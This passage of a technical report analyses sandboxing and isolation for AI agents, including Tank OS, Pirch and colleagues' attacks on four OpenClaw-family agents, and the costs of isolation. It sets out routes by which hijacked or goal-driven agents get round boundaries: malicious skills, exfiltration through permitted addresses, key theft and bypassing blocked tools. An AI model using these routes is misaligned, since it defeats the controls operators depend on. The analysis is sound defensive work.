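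Narrow credentials would not have prevented the shutdown, because the agent had permission to perform it. Microsoft says that in production the agent can now read freely, needs a person's approval for every change and can't delete anything. The product documentation describes an autonomous mode in which the agent acts with its own identity, so the approval rule apparently doesn't cover every configuration. The team is building a separate program that would judge each change by the operation, its target and how current the supporting evidence is. Low-risk changes could then go ahead without a person's approval.

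In the redesign, before the model starts work, the runtime also chooses which tools, memory and credentials are available based on the requester's role. Otherwise, when several people share one agent, someone with few permissions could get it to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves.

Microsoft's ordinary identity tokens last about an hour, and its tokens for individual tool calls work once. Microsoft gives few other figures, and neither the documentation nor the engineers' account reports how often the agent caused harm before and after the redesign. Of the four failures, the redesign looks strongest against the GitHub login and the uploaded image, which the new boundary should block. A filter that removes passwords from tool results before they reach the model is still an internal pilot. Preventing another mistaken shutdown still depends mainly on a person paying attention.

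### Does every effect pass through a check?

These designs rely on complete mediation, the operating-systems principle that every action that matters must pass through a check. Pirch and colleagues apply this principle to agents, arguing that a sandbox works only if it mediates all the relevant effects. They also tested what happens when some of those effects bypass the sandbox.

The researchers ran 16 kinds of attack against OpenClaw and three related agents, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. IronClaw is a rewrite that emphasises security, and Nanobot keeps its code as small as possible. NemoClaw, from NVIDIA, puts OpenClaw in a container with a fixed configuration and filters its network traffic. The attacks came from a malicious skill or from someone able to message the agent. The researchers returned a virtual machine to a clean snapshot before each test and used a monitor in its kernel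 to check for the forbidden event. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The totals in the table leave out attacks that didn't apply to an agent.

| Agent | Successful attacks on the sandbox | Fetched an arbitrary web address | Sent an unauthorised message | All successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 5 of 5 | Yes | Yes | 16 of 16 |
| IronClaw | 1 of 5 | Yes | Yes | 7 of 12 |
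| Nanobot | 0 of 5 | Yes | Yes | 7 of 15 |
| NemoClaw | 1 of 5 | No | Yes | 11 of 16 |

OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default, and all five attacks against it on protected files, settings and credentials succeeded. The other three agents stopped most or all of these attacks. NemoClaw was the only one that blocked fetching an arbitrary web address, but it still sent messages to outsiders. In the tests, it needed the messaging service Telegram to talk to its user, and nothing checked who else it contacted there.

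All four agents also let one user extract another user's data. NemoClaw's sandbox surrounds the whole agent, so it does not separate users who share that agent. A stronger boundary between the agent and the host would not have changed this result.

The totals aren't a reliable ranking. IronClaw avoided some attacks because it lacked the feature they targeted, and Pirch and colleagues mostly used recommended default settings, which a careful operator could tighten. They also chose attacks to test particular safeguards, so the success rates don't predict how often real attackers would succeed. The pattern is still good evidence for the principle, because safeguards on one route did not protect routes that had none.

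Microsoft found the same weakness in Azure SRE Agent and has since fixed it. When one tool blocked an action, the agent could still carry it out through another channel. But complete mediation guarantees only that each action is checked. In Anna's case, every deletion passed through the egress filter, the credential proxy and the mail provider's own permissions, and each applied its rule correctly.

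## Tank OS examined layer by layer

Tank OS combines a bootable image, a rootless container and a gateway to outside services on a machine dedicated to running OpenClaw. Sally Ann O'Malley, a principal software engineer in the office of Red Hat's chief technology officer and a core maintainer of OpenClaw, released it in April 2026. According to WonderLab's walkthrough for programmers, *One Open Source Project a Day (No.52)*, she built it over a weekend from about 500 lines of scripts and build files.

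### Purpose and present state

In Red Hat's announcement, O'Malley says she wanted OpenClaw to be "reasonably sandboxed" and the setup to be easy to copy to many machines. She had been starting virtual machines and installing packages by hand, so their configurations could diverge. She pictures a lab where a dozen machines boot the same image and restart into a new one whenever the digest in the registry changes. She also wanted to separate the operating system from the agent's data and keys. In an ordinary installation they share one writable file system, which makes it hard to tell what changed after something goes wrong.

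"Reasonably sandboxed" is a modest aim, but WonderLab suggests that companies could use Tank OS "almost directly as a production reference architecture". Red Hat describes Tank OS as early-stage research, not an official product, and doesn't guarantee that it will ever become one.

Tank OS is still a small project. It had 104 GitHub stars when WonderLab described it and 308 by 24 July, according to the page of LobsterTrap, the group that hosts it under the description "AI Agent Security Experiments". It has guides to building and setting up the system, but at least one new user had trouble getting started in June. nicholasburr (2026) reported in *fix* that OpenClaw would not start on a newly created virtual machine because nobody had set a token for its gateway, the program through which people control the agent. This was the safe way to fail, because the gateway would otherwise have accepted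 network connections without a password. nicholasburr proposed a correction to the setup script and the guide, which O'Malley had not yet accepted on 16 June. It is unconfirmed whether she has accepted it since, or whether Tank OS has any numbered releases.

Red Hat's later announcements concern the software around Tank OS. On 9 September, Watt (2026) announced the company's support for the body behind OpenClaw in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*. Red Hat has also assigned engineers, led by O'Malley, to OpenClaw and OpenShell. The commercial work that Hof reported in October builds on OpenShell.

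### The machine and its Fedora base

An operator first turns the Tank OS image into a virtual disk, a cloud machine or an installation disc. The outermost boundary depends on where the operator runs it. On a laptop, Tank OS runs as a virtual machine, and the hypervisor separates the agent from the owner's files. On a dedicated computer, the owner's files are there only if somebody copies them over. Either arrangement would have protected Baude's original lecture notes from his agent, as long as he gave it only a copy. Below, "host" means the Tank OS machine, even when that machine is virtual.

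A dedicated machine also holds fewer credentials. OpenClaw 2.0's guided setup begins by scanning the computer for the user's existing AI accounts and keys, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026). It may find several on a developer's laptop, but on a new Tank OS machine it should find only what the operator has supplied.

O'Malley's build file starts from Fedora's bootable base image and adds Podman, SSH, Python and cloud-init, which applies settings such as login keys when a machine first boots. The file then creates an account called openclaw.

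WonderLab lists the settings in /etc as read-only, like the programs in /usr, although bootc leaves /etc writable by default. Tank OS could override that default, but this is unconfirmed. An operator who relies on WonderLab's description might miss a changed setting that has survived several updates.

The image also has two published addresses. Red Hat's announcement lists one under its Emerging Technologies team, and WonderLab lists another under O'Malley's own account. A machine normally looks for updates at the address its image came from, so an operator should check that the chosen address still receives updates.

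### Can the openclaw user become an administrator?

The agent runs under the openclaw account, and the operator logs in to the same account to manage it. "Rootless" means only that starting the container doesn't require administrator rights, and the account that starts it may still have them. Being rootless therefore doesn't support the claim in press coverage that Tank OS leaves no path to full administrator rights, even with sudo.

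WonderLab's version of the build file adds openclaw to wheel, the Fedora group whose members can use sudo to act as root, and a sample setup file does the same. However, the listing can't be an exact copy of a working build file, because its line allotting spare user numbers leaves out the account name, which Linux needs there. WonderLab also places the project's scripts in /opt, while nicholasburr's proposed change edits one under /usr/libexec.

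Openclaw's membership in the group is therefore unconfirmed, though other evidence suggests it. O'Malley updates machines with "sudo bootc upgrade", which some account must be able to run, and openclaw is the only account she describes creating. An operator can check by logging in as openclaw and listing the account's groups.

WonderLab's listing uses the keep-id option, so the agent has the same user ID inside the container and on the host. (WonderLab's text gives a different ID from the listing.) A process that escaped the container would therefore run as openclaw on the host. If openclaw can use sudo without a password, the process could then become root and change the host's settings or install a different system image. A separate administrator account that the agent never uses would remove this risk with little extra work.

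### The agent's container

OpenClaw runs in a rootless Podman container. Quadlet, a Podman feature, turns a short unit file describing the container into a service for systemd, the program that starts and supervises other programs on most Linux systems. systemd starts OpenClaw at boot and restarts it if it crashes. When the operator types an "openclaw" command on the host, a small wrapper passes it into the container.

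O'Malley writes that she declares the OpenClaw service in the operating-system image, but this doesn't mean the image includes OpenClaw's software. The unit file that WonderLab prints pulls the agent's image from OpenClaw's own registry under the tag "latest". If the project's real file does the same, which is unconfirmed, the digest of the Tank OS image fixes the name of the agent's image but not its contents.

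This would weaken two of the main claims for the system. The first is that all machines in a fleet run the same software versions. Podman normally downloads an image only if the machine doesn't already have it. A machine that first started in May could therefore still be running May's OpenClaw, while one that first started in September runs version 2.0, even though both have the same Tank OS digest. The second is WonderLab's claim that one command returns both the operating system and the agent to their previous versions. A bootc rollback would restore the older system, but it doesn't change the openclaw user's home directory, where the agent image is stored.

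O'Malley could correct this with one line in the unit file giving the digest of a tested OpenClaw image. Each version of Tank OS would then specify one version of the agent, and updating or rolling back the system would also update or roll back the agent. She would have to publish a new Tank OS image whenever OpenClaw needed a fix. That would be a real burden because OpenClaw has needed fixes often, but image-based systems are supposed to bring this discipline.

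### The state directory

The container's own files disappear whenever systemd recreates it. The agent's settings, conversation history and plugins persist because they are stored in one directory on the host, ~/.openclaw, which the container mounts with write access. Using one directory makes backups simple, and O'Malley considers it an advantage that updates don't change its contents.

The same arrangement lets the agent rewrite its own settings and preserves a false memory or a malicious skill through every update and rollback. Pirch and colleagues did not test Tank OS. Its container surrounds all of OpenClaw, much as NemoClaw's does, so it would probably not stop the attacks in their study that stayed within OpenClaw's own data.

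OpenClaw 2.0 adds another difficulty by moving sessions and transcripts from ordinary files into a SQLite database. Help Net Security reports that a user who wants to return to an older version must first use the newer one to restore the archived transcripts, and that sessions created since the move won't appear in the older version. If O'Malley pinned the agent's image as suggested above, and an operator then rolled Tank OS back across this change, the older OpenClaw would start without that preparatory step and could read only part of its state directory. Operators therefore need a dated copy of ~/.openclaw from before each agent update, as well as the previous system image.

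### Keys added after boot

Tank OS's public image contains no keys, which avoids the leaks that Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis measured on Docker Hub. After the first boot, the operator logs in as openclaw and saves each key in Podman's secret store. A helper script then adds the keys to the container's start-up settings and writes references to them in OpenClaw's configuration. The agent gets the keys when the service restarts. A hundred machines can therefore share one image and each have different credentials.

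Podman's secret store is not encrypted by default, although WonderLab and the documentation for service-gator describe it as encrypted. The default "file" method keeps each secret in a read-protected file, while a different method, "pass", encrypts it (Podman, 2021). O'Malley's commands don't select a method, so unless Tank OS changes Podman's settings, the keys are on the disk in readable form. The file permissions keep out other ordinary users, but not root, the openclaw user or anyone who copies the machine's disk, which on a laptop is just a large file.

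WonderLab's unit file passes the key to OpenClaw in the process's environment, the set of named values that a program receives when it starts, although WonderLab also claims that keys never appear there. The change by nicholasburr passes the gateway token the same way. O'Malley writes that OpenClaw's secret references avoid plain-text environment variables, but according to OpenClaw's documentation, a reference can point to an environment variable, a file or a program that supplies the key. If it points to an environment variable, the key is no longer in the configuration file but is still in the environment.

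Programs that the agent starts usually inherit its environment, so a hijacked agent or a malicious package it installed could probably read the key for the model and send it away. O'Malley mentions password managers such as 1Password as another source of keys. They would store keys more securely, but OpenClaw would still receive the real key. The credential proxies in Docker's and Microsoft's designs protect the key better because the agent never holds it.

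### service-gator

Tank OS keeps the real credentials for a few outside services away from the agent. LobsterTrap's *service-gator*, a gateway that runs outside the agent's container, holds the tokens for the code-hosting platforms GitHub, GitLab and Forgejo and for the work tracker Jira. The agent requests an operation through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The gateway checks the request against a list of permissions and carries it out if it is allowed.

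The case for such a gateway is strongest with Jira. According to LobsterTrap, a personal Jira token carries all of its owner's rights and can't be narrowed. LobsterTrap's similar criticism of GitHub is less justified, because GitHub offers tokens limited to chosen repositories.

service-gator's permissions are also finer than a choice between reading and writing. For code, they separate pushing a branch from opening a draft pull request, which is a proposed change that isn't yet ready to merge. Suppose an agent contributes to an open-source project. Its owner can let it push to the owner's copy of the code and open drafts on the original, but never push to the original. A person who maintains the project then decides what to merge. Another setting refuses any push to a repository that isn't a copy of another.

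The push procedure guards against Git hooks that the agent may have hidden in its working folder. service-gator makes a clean temporary clone, fetches only the stored Git data from the agent's repository, and pushes from the clone, so it never runs the agent's hooks. Any new branch name must begin with "agent-", which keeps the branch separate from protected ones. The same permission also allows another tool to update the branch of an existing pull request. LobsterTrap doesn't specify whether the naming rule applies there, so an operator should test whether the agent can overwrite a colleague's pull request.

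service-gator doesn't handle email. This is an odd gap, because WonderLab traces the project's motivation partly to OpenClaw agents that deleted people's messages. If Anna gave OpenClaw access to her mail on a Tank OS machine, it could empty her inbox just as it could anywhere else.

The gateway also checks only the requests that reach it. O'Malley doesn't list an egress filter among Tank OS's parts, so the agent can presumably contact any other address directly. If service-gator runs under the openclaw account, a process that escapes the agent's container may be able to read service-gator's tokens. LobsterTrap recommends running service-gator as a separate container, but it is unconfirmed which account Tank OS runs it under.

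As of June, service-gator had no published releases on GitHub, and its instructions use the tag "latest". Operators can still pin a version. The documentation for devaipod, another project that uses the gateway, gives an example that pins version 0.2.0.

Red Hat's spring 2026 demonstration, *BriefingClaw on TankOS*, shows one way to send less private text to model providers. Eight agents prepare a briefing for a company executive. The agent that reads private customer notes uses a model on the same machine, so the notes never leave the device, according to Red Hat. But the agent that checks the results and assembles the final package uses Anthropic's Claude, so any details from the notes that end up in the package presumably reach Anthropic too.

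### What each party can change

The table combines O'Malley's description with the usual behaviour of bootc and Podman. This assumes that the openclaw user can't use sudo. If that user can, the openclaw column matches the administrator's.

| What changes | Agent process | openclaw user | Administrator | Does an update or rollback undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System programs in /usr | No | No | Yes, by installing another image | Yes, each brings its own image's files |
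| System settings in /etc | No | No | Yes | An update keeps local changes; a rollback restores the previous version's settings |
| Files inside the agent's container | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the restart creates a new container |
| Memory, settings and plugins in ~/.openclaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The stored agent image and the user's own container settings | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keys in Podman's secret store | No, but it can read those it receives | Yes | Yes | No |
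| Data at outside services | Yes, as far as its keys and service-gator allow | Yes, with any stored key | Yes, with any stored key | No |

When people call Tank OS hardened, most mean the first row, where the design is strong. For an agent that handles mail and code, the fourth and last rows are likely to matter more, because the agent can change what they describe and bootc can't restore it.

### A test with a real flaw

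In early 2026, OpenClaw had a flaw that let an attacker take control of an agent if its user followed a malicious link. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists versions before 2026.1.29 as affected (*CVE-2026-25253 Detail*). The attacker could then change the agent's sandbox and tool settings and carry out privileged actions, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). OpenClaw was vulnerable even when it accepted connections only from its own machine.

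The fix came out before Tank OS did, so a new Tank OS machine should never have had this flaw. But suppose a later version had a flaw with the same effect, and an attacker used it to take over OpenClaw on a Tank OS machine.

Several protections would hold. The attacker could use OpenClaw's settings to turn off its own sandbox, but the Podman container around the whole program would remain. The attacker could not alter the system's programs without first escaping the container and gaining administrator rights. The attacker could not access anything on the owner's laptop except what the owner had shared with the machine. The attacker also could not read the GitHub and Jira tokens if only service-gator held them.

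The attacker could read every conversation in ~/.openclaw, take the model key, and use any mail or messaging account the owner had connected. Through service-gator, the attacker could also read the permitted repositories and push branches wherever the agent could. Without an egress filter, the attacker could send all of this data anywhere. Any false memory or new skill the attacker added would remain after a reboot, update or rollback.

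Repairing the fleet could be harder than O'Malley's account of updates suggests. If the agent's image is separate, as in WonderLab's listing, and the unit file doesn't make Podman look for a newer one, upgrading Tank OS would restart each machine with a newer system but the same vulnerable OpenClaw. Administrators would then have to update the agent separately on every machine. If the system image instead pinned the agent's digest, one new Tank OS image would deliver the fix everywhere. In either case, the operator would have to replace the stolen keys and restore ~/.openclaw from a copy made before the attack.

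### Where OpenShell would fit

O'Malley suggests supplementing Tank OS with OpenShell in production, so that Tank OS manages the operating system and OpenShell applies finer rules to the agent, including network egress filtering, file restrictions and process limits. LobsterTrap keeps its own copy of OpenShell's code alongside Tank OS.

In the test above, OpenShell would help with two of the worst exposures. Its proxy could refuse to send the stolen conversations to an unlisted address, and it adds the model provider's key outside the sandbox, so the attacker would not find the key in the agent's environment. It would offer less protection for a connected mailbox, because the attacker would be using a permitted service with valid credentials.

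Tank OS could also make OpenShell more dependable, because OpenShell's file rules need a kernel feature that some machines may lack. On a fleet of hand-configured machines, an administrator would have to check every kernel. Tank OS includes the kernel in its image, so the administrator can check one machine and then compare image digests on the rest.

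## What isolation costs in use

For someone who runs one agent on a laptop and has no fleet of machines to keep identical, isolation mostly affects setup and how often the agent interrupts. Setup usually takes more work, but interruptions can become much rarer.

### Fewer prompts

At launch, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked its user before changing a file or running most commands. In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox for shell commands. A sandboxed command can write only to the project folder and contact only approved servers, so Claude Code runs it without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut permission prompts by 84 per cent "in our internal usage", but gives no sample size, period or method. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) repeats the figure without those details.

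The effect was smaller in the code editor Cursor. Haugland and two colleagues at the company report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (2026) that sandboxed agents stop 40 per cent less often than unsandboxed ones. Claude Code had asked for approval of nearly everything, so sandboxing could remove more prompts there. Both sandboxes restrict programs through the operating system and use no image, so neither figure measures the effect of a container or a microVM. With a container or microVM, the operator can switch prompts off altogether, as Docker suggested for NanoClaw.

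Losing the approval prompts does little harm if people don't read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of them. In a controlled study, a research firm hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so developers at work may be more careful, but they presumably tire in the same way.

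Anthropic used the study to promote auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans since August 2026. It blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands and needs far less setup than a container, but an isolation boundary would limit what the other 11 per cent could reach.

Sandboxes also interrupt work in a new way. Haugland describes agents that kept retrying a blocked command without asking for the permission it needed. Cursor changed the error messages to identify the restriction that blocked the command and sometimes to recommend asking the user for more access. Agents then recovered much better, but some permission prompts returned.

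### Start-up time

A one-second startup delay matters little when an agent spends an hour in one environment, but it matters when a harness creates a new environment for every small step. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs can be excessive for a Python call that lasts 50 milliseconds. The system it describes uses restrictions in the host's kernel instead of an image and is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds.

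Amazon reports that Firecracker starts in 125 milliseconds and has 5 MiB of memory overhead. These figures don't apply to Docker's monitor or other microVMs, and the 5 MiB doesn't include the memory that the agent's own programs use.

Starting the environment may also be a small part of the wait. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One cluster of nearly 160 machines creates about 3 million environments a day from a huge collection of images, many of which are rarely reused. In one test, downloading whole images before starting made the work take 1.7 times as long. Loading image data only when a program needed it reduced disk writes by 57 per cent.

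Loading libraries takes time too. *Readie* (2026) describes a system that keeps snapshots of containers that have common Python packages already in memory. For each new script, it picks the smallest snapshot that contains most of what the script needs, starts a separate copy, and destroys the copy afterwards. This reduced both start-up time and total time on 15,000 scripts.

### Memory

One DeepSeek machine can hold up to 3,200 containers but only 800 microVMs. Based on the cluster's total memory of about 250 terabytes, that is roughly half a gigabyte per container and two gigabytes per microVM. This difference may overstate how much extra memory the isolation itself requires, because Huang and colleagues recommend microVMs for security tasks and for operating graphical programs, which may need more memory anyway.

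An agent's environment is nearly idle while the agent waits for its model, then suddenly needs a lot of memory for a build or test run. Wu, Liao and Gu (2026) point out in *Tide* that the host often can't recover this memory afterwards. The guest kernel mixes the finished tool's data with data the harness still needs, and the host can't tell them apart.

Their system gives the harness and each tool separate regions of memory. When a tool exits, the host discards its region. During a long wait for the model, the host moves the harness's region to disk. They tested it in Firecracker with recorded runs of six tasks on each of three coding agents:

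| Agent | Reduction in memory held | Increase in harness time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 45.3% | 5.1% |
| OpenClaude | 41.0% | 1.1% |
| Codex | 34.2% | 1.9% |

Each agent ran each task only once, so the differences between the rows mean little. The saving is still large enough to suggest that much of the memory an agent's microVM holds is wasted rather than needed to run a second kernel.

Cloud companies can spread the overhead of isolation over many customers, but on a laptop it all falls on one machine. Cursor considered virtual machines for its macOS sandbox but rejected them for "unacceptable startup latency and memory overhead", according to Haugland, who gives no measurements.

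### Slower files and connections

gVisor's extra kernel adds work to each system call. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents deployed in healthcare, reports that gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and made reading a file from start to finish about 20 to 40 per cent slower. According to the same account, the connection delay is negligible beside the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds that the model takes to respond, and slower reading has little effect on response times because the model doesn't have to wait for files.

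That reasoning applies to an agent that spends most of its time waiting for its model. A coding agent that compiles a large project reads thousands of files between model calls, so the slowdown would be more noticeable. *Sandlock* adds that some build tools depend on fine details of how Linux handles system calls, which can make them slow or unreliable under gVisor.

A virtual machine has drawbacks that don't appear in timings. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, first ran entirely inside one. If the virtual machine failed to start, the user couldn't ask Claude what was wrong. Anthropic therefore moved the harness to the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. It also moved locally installed tool servers to the host, partly because they were hard to audit in the virtual machine and some had to work with programs on the host. Anthropic considers the effect of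 moving the harness minimal, since the virtual machine still confines the code Claude runs. The tool servers, however, now run on the user's machine like any other installed software.

Corporate security teams complained that the software they use to watch programs on employees' computers couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

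### Graphics cards

An agent needs a graphics card if it runs a model locally or writes code for graphics cards, but not if it only uses a remote model. Graphics cards are hard to share safely. Alex Zenla, founder of the security company Edera, told LinuxInsider that many graphics drivers are large, closed-source programs with the same privileges as the kernel. A bug in such a driver can expose all of the host kernel's memory. Containers that share a card through the host's driver can all send requests to that driver.

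The usual alternative is passthrough, which gives a virtual machine direct access to a physical card. It runs at nearly full speed, but only that virtual machine can use the card. Zenla thinks graphics cards are a decade behind processors in this respect. She offers no measurements, and her company, Edera, sells a product for the problem, so the decade is best taken as a figure of speech.

DeepSeek lets its users choose between sharing a graphics card and reserving one. In shared mode, several containers use one card, which suits light work. In exclusive mode, one container reserves the card, which suits jobs such as timing new graphics code. Both modes use existing containers, and the platform makes only a best effort to clean up after each task. Huang and colleagues intend this setup for short jobs that need little isolation.

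An operator who only wants a local model can avoid much of the difficulty by running the model as a separate service. The agent then sends it requests over the network and never needs access to the driver.

### SideKernel and what puts users off

Prasakis's (2026) survey at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reported in *SideKernel*, suggests that speed is not individual developers' main complaint about isolation. Of the 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 currently ran their agents in a sandbox, seven had stopped, and 35 had never used one.

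The 33 current and former sandbox users could each name more than one difficulty. Eight said they had to set everything up from scratch, eight had trouble with networking, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Only four said the sandbox was slow. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty, but six of the seven former users said the security wasn't worth the effort.

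Prasakis used these answers to design SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Claude Code on Macs. Its threat model is a hostile agent with full control inside the sandbox, whatever made it hostile. SideKernel therefore has to protect the host's files, except those the user shares, and limit what the agent can send to the network.

SideKernel's monitor program uses Apple's Virtualization framework to start a small Linux kernel with an Ubuntu file system, both pinned by hash. It attaches the folder where the user typed the command. A credential proxy on the host keeps Claude's key outside the sandbox. The agent can request other files from the Mac one at a time, and the user approves each request in a window outside the sandbox. Network services that start inside the sandbox become available on the Mac automatically, and SideKernel copies in the user's Claude skills and plugins.

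Several of these conveniences weaken the boundary, and Prasakis acknowledges some of the risks. The agent can destroy anything in the attached folder and expose a malicious service to the Mac. The network stays open until the user turns on a switch that blocks everything except Anthropic's service. Even that exception can be a risk. An outside researcher reported to Anthropic an attack on Cowork that sent files out through the same permitted address. The attack worked because Cowork's filter checked the destination but not whose account received the files. Anthropic has since corrected the filter.

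Prasakis then listed 21 other sandboxes and kept those that ran microVMs locally on a Mac and gave the user an interactive shell. Five qualified, but one, VibeBox, would not run. Prasakis put the remaining four and SideKernel through 23 tests of features related to the survey's complaints. A sandbox passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the task, however awkward.

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setting up (9) | Total (23) |
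|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

SideKernel and Docker's product tied for the top score but had different strengths. Only SideKernel let users paste an image into Claude or reuse the Mac's existing login. Docker's product was the only one that showed which sites the agent had contacted, and unlike SideKernel it could permit chosen sites while blocking the rest. Each feature earned one point, so pasting an image counted as much as filtering network access. All five products failed the file-change test because programs inside were not notified when the user edited a file on the Mac, so a tool that rebuilds a project after every change may miss the edit.

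Prasakis designed the survey, built one of the competitors, wrote the tests and did the scoring, and acknowledges that this could bias the results. Fixed pass criteria reduce the bias but can't remove it. Nobody timed users or watched them work. The tests didn't measure speed or include attempts to break out of any sandbox, and SideKernel has had no formal security review. SideKernel supports only Claude Code, and Prasakis tested it on two types of Apple chip and one version of macOS.

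A third of the coding-agent users in the survey worked in security, so the true share of developers who use a sandbox is probably well below 38 per cent. Better usability might not raise that share much, because 21 of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox had never considered it, and only four had looked into one and found it too difficult.

### Two setups and their faults

A guide in Fedora Magazine describes how to set up a microVM from scratch with a Podman option that starts each container as a microVM in a few hundred milliseconds. The user writes a build file, a start-up script and a file that sets the memory, folders and user IDs. The guide also offers a script that reduces this to three commands.

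The microVM's default memory and processor limits are too low, so the kernel may kill the agent's programs. One example configuration raises them to 4 gigabytes and four processors. With versions of the libkrun library before 1.8, the Enter key doesn't work in a coding agent. The microVM also ignores the user account named in the build file and always starts as root, so the start-up script has to switch to an ordinary account. None of these problems is hard to fix, but a user who doesn't know about the Enter key fault could spend hours on it.

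The guide describes a microVM as "not a bulletproof boundary" and recommends a full or cloud virtual machine for software that may be dangerous. Its example also keeps Claude's credentials in a folder inside the environment and sets no limits on the network, and a stronger boundary wouldn't close either gap.

*MegaClaw*, a project by lovato, grew out of frustration with OpenClaw's official Podman setup. Its page lists three problems. The standard image had no web browser, and the setting meant to add extra packages didn't work with Podman. Rootless Podman's mapping of user IDs, which protects the host, also stopped OpenClaw from opening its own settings file. The setup also skipped the guided configuration that new users need. These are one user's findings from early 2026, and OpenClaw may have fixed the problems since.

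MegaClaw starts from an image that already includes a browser. The user then completes the guided configuration once, and Podman saves the result as a new image. OpenClaw can now open its settings, but the image contains the user's API keys, so lovato warns never to upload it to a registry. The decoy images on Docker Hub showed how quickly strangers find keys in published images.

To use OpenClaw's control page from another computer, the user also has to open the gateway to the local network and tell Chrome to treat an unencrypted address as secure. lovato strongly recommends using the page only on the same machine.

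### Installing software on a read-only system

An agent often discovers halfway through a job that it needs another program. According to lovato, OpenClaw installs packages on demand with Homebrew, a package manager. Linux package managers normally put programs in /usr, which is read-only on a bootc system such as Tank OS. The read-only /usr keeps the machine identical to its image, but it also stops the agent from installing the programs it needs.

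If the agent needs a program that the image lacks, one option is to add it to the build file and rebuild the image. Everyone can then see what changed, and a rollback removes it. But the agent has to wait while someone edits the file, builds the image and restarts the environment. Fedora Magazine's build file shortens the wait by putting the list of packages after the slower, rarely changed steps, so adding one package doesn't repeat them. DeepSeek goes further and assembles each environment from a base image and separately versioned layers of tools and task files.

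Another option is to install the software somewhere writable. The setup in the same guide keeps Python and the project's libraries in a folder that survives restarts, so the agent can add a library in seconds without changing the image. This works for most libraries but not for programs that must change system directories. A malicious library in that folder also survives every reset, as a malicious skill does.

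SideKernel's "save" command extends this to the whole system by keeping installed packages and changed settings and loading them into every later sandbox. Prasakis lists no risk for this feature, but a malicious package would also be loaded into every later sandbox, including those for unrelated projects.

The operator can also leave the outer system read-only and give the agent a container or microVM inside it, where the agent can install what it likes. Tank OS does this for OpenClaw. The inner environment uses additional memory, and some protections don't work when nested. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that a coding agent's own sandbox may need kernel features that aren't available in a container, and that it may then switch to weaker protection without notifying the user.

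For most operators, a nested environment is the best place to experiment. Once a program proves useful, they can add it to the image with one new line in the build file, which a reviewer can see.

### When users loosen the boundary

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. A user who tires of this can usually remove the obstacle by granting one broad permission. If the agent can't find a file, the user shares the whole home folder. If the kernel refuses an operation, the user adds the privileged option, and if a download fails, the user allows connections to every address. The work continues immediately, and the user has little reason to reverse the change later.

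These shortcuts can remove the protection the stronger boundary was meant to provide. Zenla told LinuxInsider that privileged containers and writable host folders are common misconfigurations that let agents escape.

The best usage data concern permission prompts, and they show that people readily loosen the rules. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program to run, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

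Some of those sessions were probably safe, because Anthropic provides a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run without prompts. Neither these figures nor Prasakis's survey covers folder mounts, extra privileges or network rules. The figures make it likely that users often loosen containers too, but they don't give a rate.

Designers can make the narrow permission as easy to grant as the broad one. SideKernel's request for a single file takes one command and one approval, so the user has less reason to attach the home folder. Docker's product lets the user permit a blocked site while the agent is running. Cowork can attach a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deletion, according to Anthropic. With that setting, Baude's agent could not have deleted his notes, though it could still have overwritten them.

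## Whether isolation holds when an agent acts against intent

An agent may look for a way around a boundary that blocks its task, much as users loosen one that gets in the way of their work. Isolation is meant to limit the harm even then. The limit should hold whether the agent is confused, hijacked or pursuing an aim of its own, because operators need to know only what the agent can reach. They don't have to predict what it will do in situations they haven't seen, as developers do when they train good behaviour into a model.

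That is a good argument, but it depends on four conditions:

- The boundary's code is sound, so the agent can't exploit a flaw in the kernel, the hypervisor or the container software.
- The configuration is correct, so the boundary that exists is the one the operator believes exists.
- Something checks every connection that remains open, and the agent can't take over the program that does the checking.
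- The people and systems that use the agent's output treat it with care.

A mistaken agent finds a weak point only by chance. An agent with an aim can try all four.

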